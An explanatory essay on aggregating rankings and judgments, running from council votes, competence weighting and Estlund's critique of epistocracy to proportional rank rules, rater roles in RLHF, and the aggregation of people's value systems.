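Suppose both premises are true, so the council should build the harbour. In a very large council, a share p of the members accept each premise, but only p² accept the conclusion, because they must be right about both. A direct vote on the conclusion therefore succeeds only if p² is above 0.5, which means p must be above 0.707. A vote on the premises needs only p above 0.5, and Pigozzi's procedure needs p above 0.618. If at least one premise is false, a very large council will reject the harbour under all the procedures, provided that p is above 0.5. When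 p is below a procedure's threshold, a very large council using it will always reject the harbour, which is right in three cases out of four if each premise is true with probability 0.5.

Small groups can be an exception if their members are barely competent. Majorities for both premises then often arise by chance, so voting on the premises leads the council to build too many harbours. Otherwise, Hartmann and colleagues recommend giving the conclusion little weight. They compared voting on the premises with the best possible use of the same judgments by an outsider who knew how competent the members were and how probable the premises were beforehand. In a typical case with 11 members, voting on the premises was almost as reliable. If the outsider had to guess the members' competence, overestimating it did little harm because she would then follow their majorities on the premises, but underestimating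 it made her much less reliable.

The advice to discount conclusions doesn't apply to rankings. If the wall is better than the library and the library is better than the pool, then the wall is better than the pool. But Anna can get this third comparison right without getting both of the others right. At p = 0.6, a member of the harbour council accepts a true conclusion only 36 per cent of the time. A member who ranks the three projects, and discards circular answers, gets the comparison between the best and the worst right 66 per cent of the time. The council has no reason to give this comparison less weight because it follows from the other two, since it is the one on which she is most reliable.

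## Whose rankings should count, and for how much

If a council wants to know which project is best, it can treat each person's ranking as evidence. It doesn't have to trust every ranking equally, and it has no reason to give extra weight to people who stand to gain from the decision. An engineer from another county, who will never use the wall, the library or the pool, may therefore be the best person to add to Anna's committee. If the council is collecting preferences instead, the engineer's expertise gives her no claim to take part, while Bert has a claim because he will have to live with the result.

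### Weighing judgments by competence

Suppose Anna is right 90 per cent of the time about which of two projects is better, five colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time, and all six err independently. Anna judges that the wall is better than the library, and the five judge the opposite. If the wall is better, the probability that all six would answer this way is 0.9 × 0.4⁵. If the library is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6⁵, which is slightly smaller. So if both possibilities were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the wall is better is now 54 per cent. A sixth colleague of the same accuracy who agrees with the five lowers this to 44 per cent.

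The council can reach the same verdicts by giving each member a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is her probability of being right, and adding up the weights on each side. With natural logarithms, Anna's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.41. She outweighs five of them, whose weights add up to 2.03, but not six, whose weights add up to 2.43.

For independent judgments on a question with two equally probable answers, no procedure is right more often than a vote with these weights. A member's best weight doesn't depend on who else is on the committee, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) find somewhat surprising in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right 40 per cent of the time gets −0.41, so the council should count her judgment in favour of the project she ranks lower. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically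 optimal procedures* extends the result from votes to other inputs, such as degrees of belief. If Anna says she is barely sure that the wall is better, the council can give that answer less weight than one she is confident about.

The weights also work for whole rankings. To find the most probable strict ranking on Condorcet's assumptions, the council multiplies each member's Kemeny distance from a ranking by her weight, and selects the ranking with the smallest total. In the committee of seven where the largest group, three members, submitted c, b, a, the unweighted Kemeny rule selected a, c, b. If one of those three is right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else is right 60 per cent of the time, the weighted rule selects c, b, a, which moves the wall (a) from first place to last.

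Competence matters for membership too. Anna alone is right 90 per cent of the time. If two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time join her and all three have equal votes, the majority is right only 79 per cent. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, show that two newcomers improve a group if their best weights add up to more than the best weight of any existing member. Two people at 60 per cent therefore help as long as nobody already on the committee is above 69 per cent. With the best weights, newcomers can't do harm, because Anna's vote would outweigh theirs.

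All of this assumes that the members' errors are independent. If the six colleagues who outvoted Anna had just repeated what one of them thought, their combined weight should be 0.41 instead of 2.43. A council that wants the truth should therefore prefer a member with her own sources of information to a slightly more competent one who always agrees with a colleague.

### Finding out who is competent

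The council rarely knows anyone's probability of being right. Abramowitz and colleagues consider five experts, three of whom are right 60 per cent of the time, one 70 per cent and one 90 per cent. With the best weights, the most accurate expert outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent with equal votes. They then imagine a chair who doesn't know these figures and estimates each expert's competence from how often the expert agrees with the chair.

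A chair who is right 60 per cent of the time will underestimate every expert, and will think the best one is right only 58 per cent of the time. The chair would have to be right more than 96 per cent of the time to set weights that reproduce the best possible rule. Yet with the 60 per cent chair's rough weights, the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time, because the weights put the experts in the right order. A chair who is right only 40 per cent of the time will mistake good experts for bad ones and give them all negative weights, and on the same model the group is then right only about 10 per cent of the time.

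On factual questions, the council can often do better than this chair by checking how many of an engineer's predictions came true. It usually has no such record for questions of value, because no later event will show that the library was better than the pool. A council that looks for good judges by checking who agrees with it will find people who share its values, whether or not those values are correct.

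It can still look for indirect signs of competence. Someone who knows what each project would do, whose comparisons don't form a circle and who has nothing to gain is probably a better judge. Residents of the flood plain may deserve extra weight because they know what a flood is like, though their interest in the wall may also bias them. But two people can meet every such test and still disagree about whether safety matters more than leisure. Equal weights are then a sensible default. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work showing that a simple majority can be nearly as accurate as the best weighted vote if everyone judges better than chance.

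### Whether the best judges should decide

Even if the council could identify the best judges of value, it may not follow that those judges should choose the project. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), sets out the general argument for letting them choose: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that there are such truths, or that only an elite knows them. Estlund accepts the first two premises for the sake of argument but denies that those who know should therefore rule.

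In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls the step from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows better than her patients what treatment they need, but her right to treat them comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks this basis must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes, for example, people who believe that their race has a right to rule others. Some mistaken views still qualify, so even if one religion is true, its followers can't justify ruling others by appealing to doctrines those people reasonably doubt. In Cato Unbound (2006), he made the same point about giving extra votes to economists or college graduates, who may know best but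 whose superior judgment some reasonable citizens could doubt.

Estlund still thinks competence matters. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, he argues, tossing a coin would do just as well and cost much less. He compares elections to jury trials. A jailer should not free a convict just because he privately thinks the jury was wrong, and part of the reason is that trials tend to reach correct verdicts. He thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view.

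How much weight Anna's ranking should get depends largely on how the committee's ranking will be used. In the earlier example, the council uses the weights to decide what to believe. It can give Anna's opinion more than five times the weight of a colleague's without giving her authority over anyone, because it still chooses the project itself. But if the town has committed to building whichever project the committee ranks first, the same weights give Anna more power than her colleagues, and residents can ask why she should have so much. That question is harder to answer for values than for engineering. A resident who cares more about leisure than safety has reason to doubt that Anna, who puts safety first, is right more often than he is.

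Defenders of expert rule can reply that reasonable people also disagree about the merits of majority voting, so Estlund's requirement may leave no acceptable procedure. To avoid this result, Estlund must explain why unequal votes need a more widely acceptable justification than equal ones.

### Who is affected

If the rankings express preferences, the council needs a different test for who should take part. According to the all-affected principle, as Angell and Huseby (2020) state it in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. They base the principle on personal autonomy, since people should be able to influence the decisions that shape their lives. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö finds the principle natural for those who see democracy as a way of combining interests.

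Taking preferences seriously is not enough to establish the principle. A library enthusiast on another continent may strongly prefer that the town build the library. If the council's only aim were to satisfy preferences, it would have to count hers. The council can leave her out only by assuming that preferences matter because of how the outcome affects the people who hold them.

It is also hard to say whom a decision affects, because the answer can depend on who votes. Suppose 50 residents prefer the wall and 49 prefer the library, but the wall would divert floodwater onto the land of two farmers outside the town. If only residents vote, the wall wins and the farmers' land floods, so the farmers should have had votes. If the farmers vote too, they side with the library, which wins by 51 to 50. Their land is then unaffected, so it seems they should not have had votes.

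The council could escape this circle by including everyone whom any of the projects would affect. But someone also has to decide which projects to put on the ballot, and that decision affects people too. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concludes that a coherent version of the principle must include everyone whom some possible decision, on some possible agenda, might affect. This would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, so the principle would do little to help the council decide where one electorate ends and another begins.

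The words "only if" are also a problem because they exclude people. A resident who can't swim, lives on a hill and never reads may have no interest at stake in any of the three projects, even though she pays the same taxes and obeys the same laws as everyone else.

Future residents raise a further problem, since a flood wall may stand for a century. Tännsjö argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so the principle doesn't require anyone to consult them. His argument may rescue the principle, but anyone who thinks the wall could save those people's homes will find it hard to accept. A committee that judges value doesn't face the problem in this form, because it can consider future residents without giving them votes.

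### How much people stand to gain or lose

Goodin's conclusion is less alarming if votes vary in weight, because a person barely affected by a decision would have barely any influence on it. Angell and Huseby argue that a person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects her. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which has one supporter and matters more to that supporter than to both opponents together. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but all three pass if votes are weighted proportionally, and each person then gets her way on the decision that matters most to her.

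A utilitarian argument also supports such weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) that, in a choice between two alternatives, a majority vote maximises total utility if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes. A person's stake is the difference in utility between the outcome she prefers and the other one. In the earlier example, two residents would gain slightly from the pool and the third will lose her house without the wall. If their stakes are 1, 1 and 10, the wall wins by 10 to 2.

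With three alternatives, one weight per person is not enough. The third resident has a large stake in whether the town builds the wall, but if it doesn't, she may hardly care whether it builds the library or the pool. Giving her whole ranking a weight of 10 would also let her settle how the library and the pool compare. The council would need to know each person's stake in each pair of projects. That amounts to asking how much each project is worth to each person and adding up the answers, which makes the rankings unnecessary.

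Proportional weights may seem to favour the rich, who own more and so have more to lose. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) would avoid this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't always a large interest. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that a poor community needs for its traditional way of life. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. But equal totals put people affected by many decisions at a disadvantage. If ten decisions affect Bert and only one affects his neighbour, splitting his vote evenly gives him a tenth of a vote on each. She can then outvote him ten to one on a decision that matters equally to both.

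### When voters answer different questions

Competence is a reason to give someone's judgment more weight, and a large stake is a reason to give their preference more weight. A council can't apply either reason properly unless it knows whether a ballot expresses a judgment or a preference. In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff described a "mixed-motivation problem" for democratic voting. If some people vote for what they want and others for what they think is best, the result may show neither what most people want nor what most think is best.

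| Number of residents | Want | Judge better for the town | Vote according to | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Wall | Wall | Either | Wall |
| 30 | Wall | Library | Judgment | Library |
| 30 | Library | Wall | Preference | Library |

Suppose 100 residents vote on whether their town should build a wall or a library. Forty want the wall, think it would be better for the town, and vote for it. Another thirty want the wall but vote for the library because they think the town needs it. The last thirty think the wall would be better for the town, but they want the library and vote for it. The library wins by 60 votes to 40, although seventy residents want the wall and seventy judge it better for the town. If votes are statements about the common interest, as Estlund interprets them, the last thirty misstated their opinion, but the count would be the same.

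Weighting ballots can make double counting worse. If some voters have already taken the threat to a neighbour's house into account in their judgments, giving the neighbour's ballot extra weight counts the same loss again.

The council could ask everyone for two rankings, one of what they want and one of what they judge best for the town. Here both would favour the wall. In other cases they would conflict, and the council would have to decide which question it wanted answered. People could also submit their preferences for both rankings, though a committee can make this harder by requiring its members to explain their judgments to one another.

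### Whose rankings the result matches

Even if everyone answers the same question and every ballot has the same weight, the result can match some people's rankings much more closely than others'. In the committee of seven, plurality over rankings selects c, b, a, while pairwise majority voting and the Kemeny rule select a, c, b. The table shows how many of a member's three comparisons each result matches.

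| Result | Three members with c, b, a | Two members with a, b, c | Two members with a, c, b | Total for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | 3 each | 0 each | 1 each | 11 of 21 |
| a, c, b | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each | 13 of 21 |

Both procedures satisfy anonymity, meaning that neither takes account of who submitted which ranking. But plurality gives three members everything they asked for and two members nothing. The pairwise result has the highest total possible for a strict ranking and gives every member something, though the largest group does worst. The choice of procedure therefore helps decide whose values the town will follow, and the council usually makes that choice before seeing any rankings.

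If the rankings are preferences, how agreement with the result is spread among people matters as well as the total. Suppose four of seven residents always want one order and the other three always want its reverse. Under the Kemeny rule, the three will lose every comparison, however many decisions the town makes. They can reasonably complain that their votes have no influence.

A minority of three on a seven-member committee that judges value doesn't have the same complaint. If everyone is equally competent, the three are probably wrong whenever their four colleagues disagree with them, and the committee doesn't owe them a share of the conclusions. But if the seven members made independent errors, the same three would not keep ending up on the same side. A permanent split therefore suggests that each group shares a source of error or a set of priorities, so the council may have two opinions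 before it instead of seven.

### Giving each group its share

In 1959 Kemeny also proposed choosing the ranking with the smallest average squared distance to those submitted. Lederer, Peters and Wąs revived this largely forgotten rule in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024). Squaring makes one large distance count for more than several small ones, so the rule avoids results that are very far from any one person's ranking. Rabinowicz mentions such rules as an option and calls them prioritarian.

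Suppose seven of ten people submit one strict ranking of five projects and the other three submit its reverse, so that the two groups disagree on all ten pairwise comparisons. If the collective ranking agrees with the three on x comparisons, it differs from the larger group's ranking on x and from the smaller group's on 10 − x. The ordinary Kemeny rule minimises 7x + 3(10 − x), which is smallest when x is 0, so the result matches the larger group's ranking on every comparison. The squared rule minimises 7x² + 3(10 − x)², which is smallest when x is 3, so the result agrees with the larger group on seven comparisons and the smaller group on three. Lederer and colleagues prove that whenever people submit only two different rankings, the squared rule divides the disputed comparisons in proportion to the size of the groups, apart from rounding.

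They also combined three rankings of 25 cities, weighting income per head at 40 per cent and clean air and sunshine at 30 per cent each. Under the Kemeny rule, the top seven cities were the seven richest, in order of income. The squared rule moved Paris, which is rich but not very sunny, from ninth place to eighteenth.

A seven-to-three division looks fair if the ten people are reporting preferences, but it is hard to defend if they are trying to find the true ranking. On Condorcet's assumptions, with everyone right 60 per cent of the time, the squared rule's result is about 130 times less likely to be true than the ranking the seven people gave. Lederer and colleagues accept that the ordinary Kemeny rule suits the search for truth. They recommend the squared rule for cases such as a hiring committee whose ranking should reflect a department's diverse interests.

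For the committee of seven, the squared rule selects c, a, b if ties aren't allowed. Nobody submitted this ranking. It matches two comparisons for each member who submitted c, b, a, one for each who submitted a, b, c, and two for each who submitted a, c, b. The total is 12, one fewer than for the pairwise result, but each member of the largest group now has two comparisons matched instead of one. Depending on the rule, the wall comes first, second or last on the same seven ballots.

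The squared rule does not always give small groups their share. Lederer and colleagues found cases in which it returns the exact reverse of a ranking that about 17 per cent of people submitted. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with seven alternatives, and so 21 pairwise comparisons, in which 10 per cent of people submit the same ranking. Their share is two comparisons, but the Kemeny rule gives them none and the squared rule gives them one.

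Lederer's own procedure gives them four. It puts the alternative with the highest Borda score first, removes it, and reduces the weight of each ranking according to how much it contributed to that score. It then repeats this for second place, third place and so on. People who helped to choose the top alternative have less say over the rest, so every ranking gets at least its share of comparisons, rounded down. With three alternatives this guarantees very little, because a ranking submitted by fewer than a third of the members has a share of less than one comparison, which rounds down to zero. The plurality result for the committee of seven therefore meets the requirement even though it gives two members nothing.

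A fixed formula can also override the same people repeatedly. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study formulas that score each option by its features, where people disagree about how much each feature should count. Averaging everyone's weights, the obvious compromise, can have this effect. If 60 per cent of a town want exactly the opposite weights from the other 40 per cent, the average ranks every list of projects as the larger group would.

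Baharav and colleagues treat each person's weights as an arrow and choose the collective arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. They prove that, over many decisions, the resulting ranking agrees with each group on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population, provided that projects are equally likely to vary in every direction. Suppose 60 per cent of residents care almost entirely about keeping the town quiet, 40 per cent care almost entirely about making it lively, and both groups care slightly about how it looks. If their arrows are 174 degrees apart, the ordinary average of the weights agrees with the larger group on about 93 per cent of comparisons and with the smaller on about 10 per cent. The new rule agrees with them on about 61 and 42 per cent, but it ranks projects mainly by their looks, which hardly matter to anyone, so much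 of the agreement is coincidental.

The difference may rarely be this large. In the three sets of real preferences that Baharav and colleagues examined, people's weights were so similar that every method they tried gave everyone at least their share. The methods differed only when the researchers selected more divided groups from the data.

Another way to represent a minority is to publish more than one ranking. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) considers how to replace many rankings with a few, so that the share of published rankings that put one alternative above another roughly matches the share of people who do. The committee of seven could publish both c, b, a and a, c, b. The council would learn that the members are divided about the wall but mostly think the pool is better than the library. If these are value rankings, they contradict each other, so the committee would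 be describing its members' opinions rather than stating one of its own. If the town can afford only one project, someone still has to choose between the wall and the pool.

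## Value rankings and human ratings in AI systems

Companies that build AI chatbots also combine people's rankings, and they rarely say whether they are collecting judgments or preferences. The large language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text. Its developers then commonly train it on people's comparisons of its outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the method into four steps. People called annotators, or raters, rank several responses to the same prompt. If more than one person ranked the same responses, the developers combine the rankings. They use the results to build a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often.

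Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If two responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the formula predicts that a rater will prefer y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when y scores 1 higher than z, and 88 per cent when y scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

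Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose response y. The other 27 may be mistaken if the raters were judging which response is better, but not if they were saying which one they wanted. The formula gives y the same lead in both cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard methods treat conflicting answers as noise around a shared standard, an approach that has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

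### Three roles for raters

Coyne thinks developers should first decide what the raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What disagreement means |
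|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Some raters have misread the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this response true? | Some raters are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
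| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | The group has a dispute to settle |

For the first two roles, Coyne thinks a majority label is usually enough, and developers can check raters by how often they agree. When raters supply evidence about a community's views, he wants developers to keep the percentage of raters who gave each answer. When raters have authority, majority rule is the usual starting point, but whether it is fair is a separate moral question.

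Evidence about facts resembles Rabinowicz's committee democracy, and authority resembles his popular democracy. The match isn't exact, because representatives can also vote on what they judge best. Coyne accepts that one group can both have authority and supply evidence, as a jury does on Estlund's account. Extension also collects judgments, but about what the designers would say. Raters can supply a community's views either by estimating what most people find offensive, which they can get wrong, or by reporting what offends them, as members of the sample.

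Coyne rules out combining extension with authority, since developers can't select raters for agreeing with them and then treat those raters as the public's representatives. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Yet they told raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, instead let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence.

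He recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For example, raters should supply evidence on medication doses. Designers may decide on the model's tone, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He argues that deciding whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election calls for authority, even though the question of who won has a correct answer. That last recommendation would require recruiting raters differently, because, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, the people with a stake in how a system labels things typically don't do the labelling.

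### A song with a slur in it

Coyne also considers whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music, and he recommends asking about the community's views. Suppose a user requests the lyrics of a song that contains a slur. One response prints the word and the other replaces it with asterisks. Of 100 representative raters, 60 choose the full lyrics and 40 choose the asterisks. Twenty of the raters belong to the group the slur targets, and 15 of those 20 choose the asterisks.

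If the raters are applying a company policy of using asterisks, 60 of them got it wrong. If they are judging whether the word would distress readers, the 20 probably know most about it, which is a reason to give their answers more weight. If they are evidence of what the community thinks, the finding is the 60–40 split. Two raters picked at random would agree only 52 per cent of the time, but that wouldn't indicate bad data. If the raters have authority to decide, the full lyrics win, unless the procedure gives the targeted group a special say. Coyne is therefore right that the ratings can't be interpreted until someone has chosen the raters' role.

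Coyne's recommendation for this example seems incomplete, though, because he assigns a role only to the question of whether the word is offensive. People can find a word offensive and still want it in lyrics they asked for. Even if raters were asked about offence directly and 70 per cent found the word offensive, the developers would still have to decide whether the model should print it on request. Reasonable people disagree about that, so by Coyne's own criteria the decision calls for extension or authority.

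His advice to use majority labels for facts also loses information, because a majority label treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote alike. If raters err independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority's answer is 60 per cent probable after a 3–2 vote but 88 per cent probable after a 5–0 vote. Coyne is right that percentages can mislead, since on the same assumptions a 60–40 vote makes the majority's answer almost certain. Developers who want facts should keep the vote counts for each side and calculate the probability from them.

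### What training does with disagreement

Halpern and colleagues show that training with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda scores, given enough data and if each response can have any score. A response's Borda score is how often raters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Training this way therefore meets the unanimity condition but, like Borda's count, violates independence.

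Suppose the three alternatives are now responses, and the committee of seven submits the same rankings as before (three c, b, a; two a, b, c; two a, c, b). Responses a and c each win eight of the individual comparisons and b wins five, so training gives a and c the same score, although four of the seven prefer a to c. If the developers add a reworded copy of b, c leads a by 13 wins to 12. If they add a reworded copy of c instead, a leads c by 12 wins to 11.5, counting half a win for each comparison between the copies.

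This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Someone still has to specify when two responses count as close, the same difficulty that near-identical library designs caused for the Kemeny rule.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. According to the survey, this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. For the committee of seven, the ranking is a, c, b, the same as under pairwise majority voting.

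Real reward models can violate even the unanimity condition, because they calculate every score from the same set of adjustable numbers. For example, a reward model might score responses only by length, while every rater ranks a 300-word response first, a 100-word response second and a 110-word response last. The model can give longer responses either higher or lower scores, and giving them higher scores gets two of the three comparisons right. It will then score the 110-word response above the 100-word one, which every rater preferred. Actual models use many more features, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that the failure can occur in richer models too. They also say perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. The failure matters because every standard voting rule avoids it.

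A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. It looks for a mix of responses that does at least as well, on average, as any other mix it is compared with. With Condorcet's three rankings, the model would give each response a third of the time. That seems a fair way to accommodate people's different preferences over many conversations. But if the raters were experts judging the right dose of a drug, the model would choose a dose at random when it should report that the experts disagree.

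Comparisons, like rankings, don't show how much people care. A 50–50 split can come from raters who barely care either way or from two camps that strongly disagree. The survey describes work showing that, under mild conditions, collecting two comparisons from each rater instead of one is enough to tell such populations apart.

### Ranking values by importance

Some researchers want AI systems to follow people's values more directly. They ask people how important they consider values such as security and freedom, and use the answers to produce an importance ranking. This ranking orders values, for example security above freedom, whereas a value ranking orders options by how good they are, as Anna's does when it places the wall above the library. To get from an importance ranking to a choice, one also needs to know how well each option serves each value. Researchers call the importance ranking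 and this information together a value system.

Suppose three people are deciding whether to put security cameras in the town library. They agree that security is a reason to install the cameras, and that freedom and thrift are reasons not to. Each person decides according to the value she considers most important.

| Person | Importance ranking | Cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom, security, thrift | No |
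| 2 | Thrift, security, freedom | No |
| 3 | Security, freedom, thrift | Yes |
| Majority | Security, freedom, thrift | No |

Two of the three members rank security above freedom, and two rank it above thrift. If the group combines the importance rankings first, security ranks highest and the library gets cameras. If it instead combines the choices that each member's ranking implies, it rejects the cameras by two votes to one.

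Rankings don't show how much more important one value is than another, which is part of the problem. If each person gave 60 per cent of the weight to her first value, 30 to her second and 10 to her third, the average weights would be 40 for security, 33 for freedom and 27 for thrift. Freedom and thrift together would outweigh security, so averaging would also lead the group to reject the cameras. But averaging can give a different result from the majority's, because one person with extreme weights can outweigh two with moderate ones.

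Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare this kind of conflict to the discursive dilemma. They consider experts who debate a ban on diesel cars and disregard an objection if it appeals to a less important value than the argument it attacks. A group can combine either the experts' importance rankings or their views on which objections succeed. Lisowski and colleagues prove that, if the second procedure meets certain natural conditions, there may be no importance ranking that justifies its result, so the group could not use its values to explain why it accepts some objections and not others.

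Importance rankings are attractive mainly because a system can apply them to options nobody has voted on. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give the example of participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Only about 6.5 per cent of residents voted in Paris in 2023, and studies have found that low turnout benefits wealthier citizens. A model of the whole population's values could help correct for this. But they warn that a consensus on values doesn't guarantee a consensus on decisions. They suggest choosing the value system whose decisions differ least from those of the individual value systems. In the library example, the group would then put freedom or thrift first, since either choice overrules one person instead of two.

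The guidelines classify methods by four features. One is judgment structure, or whether people agree about what serves a value. Some people think gun control promotes security, while others think owning a gun does. If these judgments are personal, a method has to combine both the judgments and the importance rankings, and the combined judgment may be one that nobody holds. If they are universal, it only has to combine the importance rankings. The other features are the ethical principle behind the method, whether it is general or tailored to one kind of decision, and whether the group calculates its result or reaches it by deliberation.

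### Finding one consensus

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, treat both parts of a value system as lists of numbers and look for the closest consensus. If person i puts a value in position Rᵢ and has weight wᵢ, they choose the collective position x that minimises the sum across people of wᵢ|Rᵢ − x|ᵖ. The number p sets the ethical principle. For example, if five people with equal weights put security in positions 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, the consensus is the median, 1, when p is 1 and the mean, 2, when p is 2, and it approaches the midpoint between the extremes, 3, as p grows without limit.

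Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first of these principles utilitarian and the last egalitarian. These names fit only if a person loses more the further the consensus is from her own ranking. That is doubtful even for preferences, because some people are indifferent between two options.

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online consultation that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in 2020. Participants divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. On average, they gave 29 points to having the municipality take the lead, 22 to letting residents do it themselves, and 5 to becoming a major energy supplier for the country. The consultation's designers identified the five values that participants mentioned most often. Other researchers then estimated how each participant ranked those values by adding up the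 points the participant gave to the policies for which each value was relevant. This produced 795 value systems, which Lera-Leri and colleagues weighted equally. The table gives the consensus positions, where 1 is the most important.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
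| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian result carries very little information about the participants. In a large group, someone will usually put a given value first and someone else will put it last, so the midpoint is 3 whatever the others think. The first two rows are more informative, but nobody in the consultation ranked the values. The researchers also began by assuming that cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies and self-determination to only three, which may have helped cost-effectiveness come first.

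Combining people's views about which policies serve which values worked less well. The most common link, between the value of leadership and the policy of having the municipality take the lead, appeared in 45 per cent of value systems. Since no link had majority support, the utilitarian consensus was that none of the values was relevant to any of the policies. A group with that value system would care most about cost-effectiveness and nature but have no way to choose a policy. The egalitarian consensus gave every link a value of 0.5, which didn't help choose a policy either.

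The second test used the European Values Study, a large survey, to compare religiosity with permissiveness in 34 countries. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured each country's preference for religiosity by the share of citizens who said religion was important in their lives. This share ranged from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia. A consensus value above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness.

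| p | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Weighting by population reverses the result when p is 1 or 2, because large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain are less religious. As p grows, the weights matter less. In the last row they have no effect, and the consensus is the midpoint between Georgia and the Czech Republic. The data also don't show that anyone prefers permissiveness to religiosity, because people who say religion is unimportant to them have not compared it with anything.

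Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined each country's views on whether divorce and same-sex parenthood promote the two values. They used the same formula and the same p for these views as for the degrees of preference, which is hard to justify if the two parts of a value system are different kinds of attitude. Whether cameras make a library safer is a matter of judgment, while how much someone cares about safety may be closer to a preference, and the case for accommodating a minority is stronger for preferences than for judgments.

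### Several agreements instead of one

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) sort participants into separate groups that each share one value system, instead of requiring a single consensus. Each participant starts with a value system and a limit on how far they will accept moving from it. The procedure links participants whose value systems are close enough for both of them. It then repeatedly moves each value system towards those of linked participants and back towards its starting point, making and breaking links as it does so. Participants resist change most on the values they consider most important.

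They applied this to 876 value systems from the Dutch consultation and to 36 countries in the European Values Study. They set everyone's limit at a quartile of the distances between participants' value systems, or at the largest distance.

| Limit | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Second quartile | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
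| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

The Dutch participants, divided into eight groups, differed sharply. One group's value system ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first among the six policies, and another's ranked it last. The countries were divided into two groups. One was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness, while the other was mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. Both groups viewed divorce more favourably than parenthood by same-sex couples.

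Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people's own value systems were much closer to their group's than to the single consensus of the 2024 method. Some of this improvement is unavoidable because smaller groups can fit their members more closely. With 876 groups of one, the fit would be perfect, and many of the 45 groups had only one member. The number of groups depends on the limits, which the researchers chose without asking participants how far they would move.

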